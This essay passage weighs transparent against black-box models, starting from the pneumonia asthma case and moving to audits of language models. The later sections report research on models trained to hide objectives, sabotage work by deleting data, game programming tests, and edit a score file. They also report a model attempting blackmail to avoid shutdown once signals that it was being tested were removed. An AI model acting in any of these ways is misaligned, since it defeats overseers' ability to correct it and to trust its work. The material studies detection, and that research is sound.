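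Ross prefers a penalty to deleting the input because the expert's marks may be imprecise. The method penalises slopes where an input should be irrelevant. It doesn't require large slopes where the input should matter, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. It can therefore make a network ignore asthma, but can't teach it how much asthma raises the risk at home.

A strong penalty on asthma alone has the same weakness as removing the column. The network can lower its predictions for wheezing patients instead, and in the invented example it would again arrive at 8.6%. The expert could mark wheezing too, but the network would then lose any legitimate information that wheezing provides.

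The slope can also be misleading for yes-or-no inputs. A network's output can follow an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both 0 and 1 but much lower at 1, so the penalty is small even though asthma still lowers the predicted risk. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted risk p, the slope in the formula equals (1 − 2p) times the slope of the log-odds, so the penalty disappears for patients with a predicted risk of 50%. A direct check after using the method is to switch the asthma entry on and off and compare the predictions.

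Ross also proposes a method for when nobody knows which input to mark. A program trains one network, marks the inputs that most affected its predictions, and trains another network with a penalty for relying on those inputs. It repeats this to produce several networks that are about equally accurate for different reasons, and an expert chooses among them. This might have shown the Pittsburgh team that a network could be accurate without relying on asthma, but they would still have had to judge which network's reasons were safe.

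### Checking an edited model

The old test cases can't show whether an edit made the model safer. The asthma rule fits those cases, so a program that recalculates accuracy for asthmatics would report a drop after the term was set to zero. And if an editor keeps adjusting curves until the scores look good, the cases used for scoring are no longer an independent test.

A team can at least measure how much its judgement affects admissions by trying the range of odds ratios for asthma that its doctors consider plausible, such as 1 to 3, and counting how many patients cross the admission cut-off. The exact choice hardly matters if few do, but if many do, the team is setting admission policy by opinion and needs evidence about similar patients who stayed at home.

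Using the edited model won't produce that evidence. If the edit keeps asthmatics in hospital, the new records will again contain only asthmatics who received hospital care, and their death rate will again be low. Caruana and colleagues observe that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to get better training data. A trial might be acceptable for asthmatics with mild pneumonia whom doctors are already unsure about admitting. The hospital may have to keep admitting the others without ever learning whether the rule was wrong.

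## When is the worry a good reason to reject the more accurate model?

A team choosing between two models usually can't find out beforehand whether the less readable one contains a harmful rule, so it has to weigh a measured gain in accuracy against a harm that may not exist. In the pneumonia project, the gain was smaller than the best-known figures suggest, and even a moderate chance of a harmful rule could outweigh it.

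### How much accuracy the team gave up

The best-known gap in AUC, 0.86 for the neural network against 0.77 for logistic regression, appears to come from the 2,287 patients whom Cooper and colleagues studied in 2005. The winning "network" in that study was really ten networks with 15,104 weights each, whose predictions the researchers averaged. But logistic regression was an unusually weak opponent, because it got worse when the researchers gave it more training cases. They suspected that the way it selected variables was to blame. Other readable models came much closer to the network:

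| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.863 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.854 |
| Simple Bayesian classifier | 0.854 |
| Rule learner | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression, 1,200 training cases | 0.828 |
| Logistic regression, all 1,601 training cases | 0.774 |

A team that wanted a readable model could have chosen the rule learner and given up 0.012 in AUC instead of 0.09. The 0.012 difference may itself be due to chance, because only 79 of the 686 test patients had a bad outcome, which gives the network's AUC a standard error of about 0.03.

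Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on the data from 14,199 inpatients that produced the asthma pattern. They cite their results table for this figure, but the table lists no neural network. It gives logistic regression an AUC of 0.843, so the network's was presumably about 0.86. A GAM without pair terms reached 0.854 and the GA2M reached 0.857. Using either of these models instead of the network would have lowered the AUC by almost nothing, but the programs that fitted them did not exist in the 1990s.

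### Why the 1997 results made the models look alike

In the 1997 comparison by Cooper and colleagues, each model selected likely survivors, and the death rates among the selected patients differed by no more than one percentage point between models, whether the models selected 10% of patients or 60%. The models seem about equal by that measure, while a lead of 0.02 in AUC seems like a modest advantage.

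The two measures count different patients. The AUC depends on how a model ranks everyone, including people so ill that no doctor would send them home. Suppose two models select the same 1,306 test patients (30%) for home treatment, 12 of whom died. The remaining patients include about 97% of those who died and two-thirds of those who survived, so they form about 65% of all the pairs in the AUC. If one model ranks an extra three in every hundred of those pairs correctly, its AUC is higher by

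0.65 × 0.03 = 0.02

Yet both models would send home exactly the same people.

A real difference between the models can look trivial because their error rates were so low. On the team's additional random splits, 1.5% of patients died among the 30% whom the nearest-neighbour method selected, and 0.9% died among those the network selected. Among 1,306 patients, that is about 20 deaths compared with 12.

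The network's advantage was clearest when each model selected 20% of patients. Only two of the roughly 870 patients the network selected had died. Its advantage over the rule learner had a p-value of 0.06, which is weak evidence given how many pairs of models the team compared.

### A break-even calculation

One percentage point of 1,306 patients is 13 deaths, so that is the most the network could have gained over another model at the 30% level. Count all 13 as lives saved. Suppose also that the network contains a hidden rule, and that the patients it sends home because of this rule have a 12-point higher risk of dying there than in hospital. The 12 points are invented, and equal the gap between 8% and 20% in the earlier asthma example. The rule cancels the gain once it affects

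13 / 0.12 = 108.3, or 109 patients

which is about 8% of those sent home.

The team doesn't know whether the rule exists, so it has to multiply the harm by a probability. On average, rejecting the network saves lives if

probability of the rule × patients affected × added risk > deaths avoided through better accuracy

The table shows how many patients the rule would have to affect before the expected harm cancels the gain.

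| Probability of the rule | Network avoids 13 deaths | Network avoids 8 deaths | Network avoids 1 death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 109 | 67 | 9 |
| 50% | 217 | 134 | 17 |
| 25% | 434 | 267 | 34 |
| 10% | 1,084 | 667 | 84 |

If the network avoids 13 deaths and has a 10% probability of containing a dangerous rule, that rule would have to affect 83% of everyone sent home for its expected harm to outweigh the benefit, so rejecting the network would be hard to justify. If the network avoids only one death, a rule that affects 84 patients is enough to outweigh the benefit.

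The probability is the hardest number to estimate. A transparent model trained on the same records may contain the same rule, so the estimate must include both the chance that the rule exists and the chance that readers would catch it in the transparent model. If the rule has a 50% chance of existing, and readers would have a 50% chance of catching it if it did, the 25% row applies. We can't get a general rate from the pneumonia case. Readers of the GA2M found three suspicious conditions among 46 findings, but nobody has shown that acting on them would harm patients, and researchers are more likely to write about a dataset in which they found something odd.

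The calculation favors the network in one respect, because the 13 patients died even though they were kept in hospital. Better accuracy saves lives only if patients at higher risk gain more from hospital care. This is plausible, but the 1997 test did not measure it.

The calculation also leaves out who bears the harm. Better accuracy would probably help many kinds of patients a little, while all the harm from a hidden rule falls on one group. Asthmatics would have reason to object to such a model even if it lowered the total number of deaths.

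### The case for small gains in accuracy

Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that even small improvements in prediction are very valuable when a disease is common and costly. Their network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, of whom five (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors had treated 280 at home, of whom five (1.8%) had a bad outcome. Following the network would have cut the share of patients admitted from 59.2% to 42.6%. About 1,256,000 people a year came to US emergency departments with pneumonia in the mid-1990s, and hospital treatment cost about $7,096 more than home treatment. The researchers therefore estimated that following the network would save $1.479 billion a year.

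The network might also have protected some patients. It recommended admission for 18 people whom doctors had sent home, and three of them (17%) had a bad outcome.

These figures come from comparing the network with doctors, but a team deciding whether to insist on transparency needs to compare it with the best readable model. The rule learner had nearly the same AUC as the network and might have saved nearly as much money.

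The estimate also depends on 132 patients whom doctors admitted but the network would have sent home. The researchers assumed that these patients would have done just as well at home. Nationally, this group would amount to about 240,000 people a year. If a hidden rule affected a tenth of them and raised their risk of a bad outcome by 12 percentage points, about 2,900 more people would be seriously harmed each year.

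### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies suggest that teams working with tabular data often lose little accuracy by choosing a transparent model. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten models identified people who had ever had a heart attack, using 442,067 responses to a US telephone health survey. The transparent model, an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which is a current program for fitting GA2Ms, had an AUC of 0.8430. The best black box, a large pretrained model for tables, had 0.8440, and even logistic regression reached 0.8405. Before the comparison, the researchers had set 0.005 as the largest acceptable gap, and the EBM stayed within it against all nine other models.

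The choice of inputs mattered much more. Adding two inputs, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, raised every model's AUC by about 0.05. Doctors often get this information only after a heart attack, so it is little use for finding people whose heart disease nobody has noticed. The transparent models relied on these inputs as much as the black boxes did, and the researchers found the problem by checking the list of inputs before training any model.

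Transparency was also unnecessary for fixing another fault. With one cut-off for everyone, the EBM detected 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Editing its curves and baseline scores reduced the gap to about one percentage point. Using separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, and also worked for a black-box model. These results all come from a single survey in which people reported their own past heart attacks, so they are weaker evidence about predicting future ones.

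Comparisons across many datasets give a less uniform picture:

- In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the EBM ranked above XGBoost, a popular black-box ensemble of trees, on a collection of public datasets where the task was to predict a number. The paper still describes a gap between transparent and black-box models. Its method narrows the gap partly by adding terms for larger combinations of inputs, which are harder to read.
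- *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) tested an additive version of a transformer, a common type of neural network, and found it about as accurate as the black-box original.
- *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network with readable internal features. It beat the standard transparent models on nearly all the datasets tested, so those models had probably missed something, but it was slightly less accurate than XGBoost on three.

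A team that tries only one transparent model can easily overestimate how much accuracy it must give up for transparency, as the 2005 results for logistic regression show. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 transparent methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. EBMs and symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, no method was consistently best.

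The accuracy gap remains large for images, sound and free text. Deep networks are generally the most accurate models when data are plentiful, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), although GAMs remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones. Some tables are exceptions, such as the intensive care records that Chang and colleagues studied, where a random forest beat the best GAM without pair terms by 0.025. That gap is larger than the one between the network and logistic regression on the 14,199 pneumonia patients.

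### Transparency or validation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of transparent models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that post hoc explanations can misrepresent a model, and that people seldom need a black box to get the best accuracy from data with meaningful columns. If she is right, a hospital that chooses a black box risks hidden dangerous rules, usually without gaining accuracy. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) go further, claiming that one can nearly always find an accurate and interpretable model, even among deep neural networks.

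That last claim relies on a looser meaning of "interpretable". Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. People can follow the comparison, but they can't read the whole learned function. A stronger reply is that people may not reliably spot dangerous rules. The break-even calculation counts only the rules that people catch as a benefit of transparency, and the doctors whom Hegselmann and colleagues tested agreed on which graphs to reject no more than would be expected by chance. This weakens Rudin's case when the black box is clearly more accurate. When the two models are equally accurate, even a small chance of catching a dangerous rule favors the transparent one.

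The philosopher Alex John London defends black boxes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have abandoned treatments that had a convincing rationale but failed in trials. London concludes that evidence of how well a system performs is a better basis for trust than an explanation. *Believing in Black Boxes* (McCoy and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that machine learning in medicine can be evidence-based without being explainable.

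The comparison with drugs is good, but it implies that a model needs more evidence than a held-out test provides. Doctors trust aspirin because trials compared people who took it with people who did not. Tests had shown only that the pneumonia network could predict deaths under usual care, and no doctor had acted on its predictions. It was not ready for routine use by the standard doctors apply to drugs.

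A trial can also miss a hidden rule. Suppose a model lowers the risk of death by one percentage point for 99% of patients and raises it by 12 points for the other 1%. The average risk falls by 0.87 points, so the trial is a success. London and McCoy could answer that drugs have rare side effects too, and that regulators keep collecting reports of them after approval.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that a heatmap shows which part of an image affected the prediction, but the reader has to guess whether the network used it for a good reason. They recommend thorough validation instead of relying on explanations for individual patients. Rudin could accept most of this, because it concerns post hoc methods and mostly doesn't apply to transparent models. But validation would probably miss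 the asthma rule if it meant only checking accuracy at other hospitals.

### Hidden rules in doctors' habits and simple scores

If a hospital rejects the black box, its patients still depend on decisions that nobody can fully inspect, because doctors can't list every pattern that influences their judgement. According to Caruana, doctors' own treatment habits produced the asthma pattern.

Simple scores have hidden problems too. The Pneumonia Severity Index, which doctors still use to help decide whom to admit, came from the same MedisGroups records as the asthma rule. Asthma is not among its 20 inputs, so a 30-year-old with asthma gets the same score as an otherwise identical patient without it. Anyone can read the whole score, but they would have to notice that asthma is missing. Cooper and colleagues note that the index also predicted deaths well among the 2,287 later patients, but that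 check, too, used outcomes under usual care.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a readable model is safe, but a weaker argument for using the black box. The harms of current practice already show up in hospitals' death rates, while a new model may add harms that nobody has measured. Doctors also differ, so one may catch what another misses, whereas a model makes the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

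### Trials, staged release and monitoring

The Pittsburgh team had options besides using the network alone or discarding it. One, reported in their 1997 results, was to combine five models, including the network and logistic regression, and select a patient as a likely survivor only if all five agreed. When this method selected about 30% of patients, 0.8% of them had died, only slightly more than the 0.7% when the team averaged the five predictions.

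A hospital could send home only those patients whom both the network and a repaired transparent model rated as low-risk. A rule hidden in the network would then not be enough to get a patient sent home. A dangerous rule could still do harm, though, if both models had learned it and readers had missed it in the transparent one.

In 1997 the team outlined a trial that would randomise clinicians to work with or without the decision aid, because randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have sent some severely ill people home. The aid would pass if patients whose clinicians used it did at least as well as other patients, and if more of them went home.

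In a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, Marrie and colleagues (2000) tested a treatment pathway that included a mortality prediction model, a particular antibiotic and practice guidelines. Cooper and colleagues (2005) cited it as a trial in which access to the model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients, but the trial can't isolate the model's effect. It was also too small to rule out a hidden rule that harms a small share of patients. If such a rule affected 2% of the patients, about 17 of them would be in the group that used the model. A 12-percentage-point rise in their risk of death would cause about two more deaths, too few to distinguish from chance.

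Staged release limits how many people a bad rule can affect. A hospital could first run the network without acting on its predictions and collect the cases where it disagreed with the doctors. In the 2005 test data, these would include the 132 patients whom the network would have sent home against the doctors' judgement. If unusually many of them had asthma, the hospital would have a reason to suspect the rule before anyone went home because of it.

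The hospital could then let doctors act on the predictions for a small number of patients. If 300 people went home and none came to serious harm, it could be 95% confident that the overall rate of harm was below about 1%. But if 2% of the 300 had the affected condition, that group would include only six people, and six good outcomes are compatible with a rate of harm as high as 39% among people with the condition.

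Monitoring can catch a common rule fairly quickly if someone is watching the right group. In the invented asthma example, the model predicts an 8% risk, but 20% of asthmatics sent home die. Suppose the hospital checks the first 50 asthmatics it sends home and stops if eight or more die. This check has an 81% chance of catching the problem and a 4% chance of a false alarm. About ten of the 50 would die, six more than if they had been treated in hospital. Sending all 1,000 home would cause 120 additional deaths.

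Those odds assume that the hospital already suspects asthma. If it has to watch 46 findings at once, the same threshold would produce about two false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the hospital would have to wait for 12 deaths among the first 50 patients in a group, which would lower its chance of catching the asthma rule to 29%. Monitoring works much better with a short list of groups to watch, and doctors who have read a transparent model trained on the same records can help write that list.

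## Does the argument apply to large language models?

Doctors who have read a transparent model of the pneumonia records can list the groups of patients that a hospital should watch. Nobody can make such a list for a large language model, a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text and then to answer requests. No transparent model does the same work, so there is none to read for comparison or to use instead.

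The worry about unknown rules still applies. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers. If the reward model scores some kind of answer too highly, the language model can learn to produce it, and those answers will also do well on any test that relies on the same scores. The asthma pattern passed its held-out test for a similar reason.

Searching for such rules is much harder in a large language model than in the pneumonia network, where a tester could switch each of 46 findings on and off. A language model takes text as input, and if its vocabulary has 50,000 pieces, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible inputs of 20 pieces.

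A hidden rule may also be a tendency that appears only in rare situations. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million. A tester who reads 2,000 random conversations has a 0.2% chance of seeing it. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases in that time. Testers can improve their chances by focusing on situations that seem risky, but then they find only the kinds of harm they thought to look for.

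### Audits of models with a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether teams could find an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a language model. The researchers trained the model to treat it as fact that reward models have certain biases, such as favouring answers that recommend bottled water or recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to give such answers and to conceal the reason from users. The experiment compared black-box access, where a team sees only the model's output, with white-box access, where it can also inspect the network. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps.

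People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes repeating it with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often fixed on an early guess. When a program ran many agents and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Just four independent attempts would have a 43% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴), so combining many agents helped less than one might expect. The researchers had also developed the agent on this game, which may have inflated both figures.

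Agents did much better when they were told what to look for. Anthropic built another agent that writes tests for a behaviour a researcher has described, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The models and tasks were different, so the gap between 13% and 88% only suggests that the description helped. But it is consistent with the findings for tabular and image models, where checking a suspected rule was far easier than discovering one.

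### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One version withholds information from users who might harm animals. Another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and they trained other models on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked, using either a weaker or a stronger method. With 14 behaviours, this gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

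Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, acted as the auditor. It investigated each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, succeeding if any of them matched. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools. The table gives the overall success rates for some of the tools. The auditor could also use ordinary chat in every case.

| Tool | Success rate |
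|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Many answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Many messages written as if by the user | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Steering the network's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools in the table are all black-box. In each, a second language model writes a wide range of prompts, and the auditor receives all the results together. This worked well for the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, while no white-box tool helped with that behaviour. When one tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on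 another.

White-box tools helped with some of the easier models. For models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate the most, because the steered models often falsely reported faults and the auditor spent time investigating them.

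The auditor also failed to use good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A white-box tool showed the auditor that the model had internal features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Much like the data scientist who saw the spike at age 38 and accepted it, the auditor saw the clue but lacked the right hypothesis.

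These success rates are little evidence of whether an auditor could clear a safe model, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the auditor faced no penalty for wrong guesses. A company that investigated ten suspicions about every model would need to know how many were false alarms.

### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

Half of the demonstration conversations in AuditBench showed the planted behaviour. Such concentrated training can leave strong traces, which is probably why the model that favoured Anthropic researchers wrote so many messages from them. A tendency that nobody planted may come from a few examples scattered through a much larger body of text, or from a flaw in the reward model that slightly affects many kinds of answers.

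Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a network's internal activity. They warn that their models may therefore be easier to audit than models whose faults develop more diffusely. A planted behaviour also comes with a written description, so a program can be used to check an auditor's guess. Auditors of an ordinary model have no list of its hidden tendencies, so they can't count how many they missed.

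Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, then had two hours to review the results without knowing which model was which. He classified all five correctly and put the probability that each saboteur was one above 97%.

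The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. In its notes on individual conversations, the agent almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when summarising thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

Catching three sabotaging models out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%. The researchers also hadn't trained the models to conceal anything, and one model's written reasoning mentioned a "hidden goal" of sabotage. The result is good evidence that an audit can catch obvious sabotage, but it doesn't test a case like the pneumonia network, where nothing in the output looked wrong.

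### Making the network itself readable

Researchers can also try to make a language model's workings readable instead of questioning it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) described an early method, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, as Fel and colleagues later did with X-rays, and traces which features cause a given behaviour. In one test, a person looked through the features behind a classifier's decisions and deleted those irrelevant to the task, and the classifier then worked better on new kinds of data. Deleting features is close to setting the asthma term to zero, and it also depends on a person recognising the unwanted cue. The researchers also found thousands of these feature circuits automatically, but that number doesn't show how much of the model they cover.

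In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to be readable from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest networks. Each unit then has just a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many units.

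They trained these networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, a program searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still make it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

The researchers then worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, another records which kind of mark opened it, and a later part of the network copies that information to the last position in the text.

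Gao and colleagues found a flaw in another circuit, which decides whether a list sits inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They saw that a longer list would dilute the average, and they confirmed that the network made mistakes on longer lists. They had found this hidden rule in a readable network, and they then checked that ordinary, less readable networks of similar ability made the same mistakes. The published pneumonia work does not include such a check.

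Gao and colleagues call weight-sparse networks "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their full explanations cover only three of 20 elementary tasks, and they picked those three circuits partly because they looked simple. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with a component at each layer to translate between the two, in the hope of explaining networks that already exist.

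*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary networks. Even so, at one minute per weight, reading ten million weights would take about 80 years of full-time work, so a program would have to do most of the reading. The pneumonia team's rule sets posed the same problem on a much smaller scale.

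### Reading words from a model's internal state

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, presents a method for ordinary language models. At each layer, the model holds its intermediate state as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how small changes in h affect the model's final state, both at that point in the text and later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. They then calculate

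word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into scores for possible next words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A reader looks at the highest-scoring words, which describe what the model is disposed to write about, even if it never does. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens.

They tried it on the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had a hidden objective. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a similar model without the objective. This is impressive, but the researchers already knew the objective and counted only those two words. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to pick these words out from ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant",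 and then guess what they meant.

The lens also exposed a tendency that ordinary testing had missed. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, so a tester could conclude that the rate in such tests was below about 2%. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model's behaviour depended partly on signs that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the internal signals for words like these, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). This shows that good behaviour in a test can depend on a condition that would be missing outside it. The 7% isn't an estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail in real use, since removing the signals may have had other effects too.

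Anthropic has also used the lens on cases from its own audits. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that reports on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a conversation in which an auditor supplied invented search results about the company. The model left them out of its answer and made up different news. While the model was processing the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently registered them as an attempt to manipulate it. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, a model that was supposed to improve a system's performance edited the file containing the score, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it did so. In both cases, the auditors already had a record of what the model had done, so the lens helped explain the behaviour but wasn't needed to find it.

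The part of the internal state that the lens can read accounts for at most 10% of the variation in that state. That percentage understates its importance for some tasks. Suppressing this part reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero on questions that require several silent steps of reasoning, although the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts.

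In a further experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal signal for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. The lens had not captured the information the model used to continue the text. A harmful habit that a model had practised often enough in training could work in the same way, and the lens's readout might then show no sign of it.

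### Can inspection show that a dangerous rule is absent?

People can read all of a small GA2M, and Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes for something comparable in language models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he writes that looking inside models might let people block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. He points out that people can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it.

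Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of neural networks, once held a similar view and now doubts it. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that without major breakthroughs, neither inspection nor questioning is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for systems far more intelligent than people. By highly reliable he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Researchers can find evidence of a deceptive mechanism in a network, but to prove there is none, they would need to know they hadn't overlooked one. Nanda asks whether that would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the network.

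A reader of the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid this problem by running only that part and leaving out the rest, where any deception would have to be. Another commenter replied, from rough recollection, that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of a model they describe. Even a much higher figure might not be enough because, as a further reply pointed out, the readable version of a network can carry over things nobody has understood, for instance in the exact strength of each feature or in features that don't quite mean what their labels suggest. The proposal works only if people know everything the "understood" part does, and current methods don't meet that standard.

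*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not claim that Anthropic's Jacobian lens can certify models. The paper says the researchers who developed the lens would not feel comfortable calling it sufficient for monitoring, because practised behaviours may bypass it and some plans may not correspond to any single word. These limits don't refute Amodei's hope, which is about what better methods could do, but they do mean that nobody can yet guarantee to a hospital, or anyone else, that a language model contains no dangerous rule.

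In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda says his team has since given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to work that researchers can test on current ones. He told 80,000 Hours the same year that he had become "a big convert to probes", simple programs that detect a chosen concept in a network's internal activity. Probes need little computing power, but someone has to choose the concept first, so they are better suited to known dangers than unknown ones. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises the more modest goal as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

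How well combining inspection and questioning works depends on whether they miss different dangerous tendencies. Suppose each misses 30% of them. If their failures are unrelated, the two together miss only 9%, but if they miss the same tendencies, they still miss 30%. The AuditBench results give some reason to expect an overlap. The average success rate was 22.2% on the models that learned from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training, and no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.
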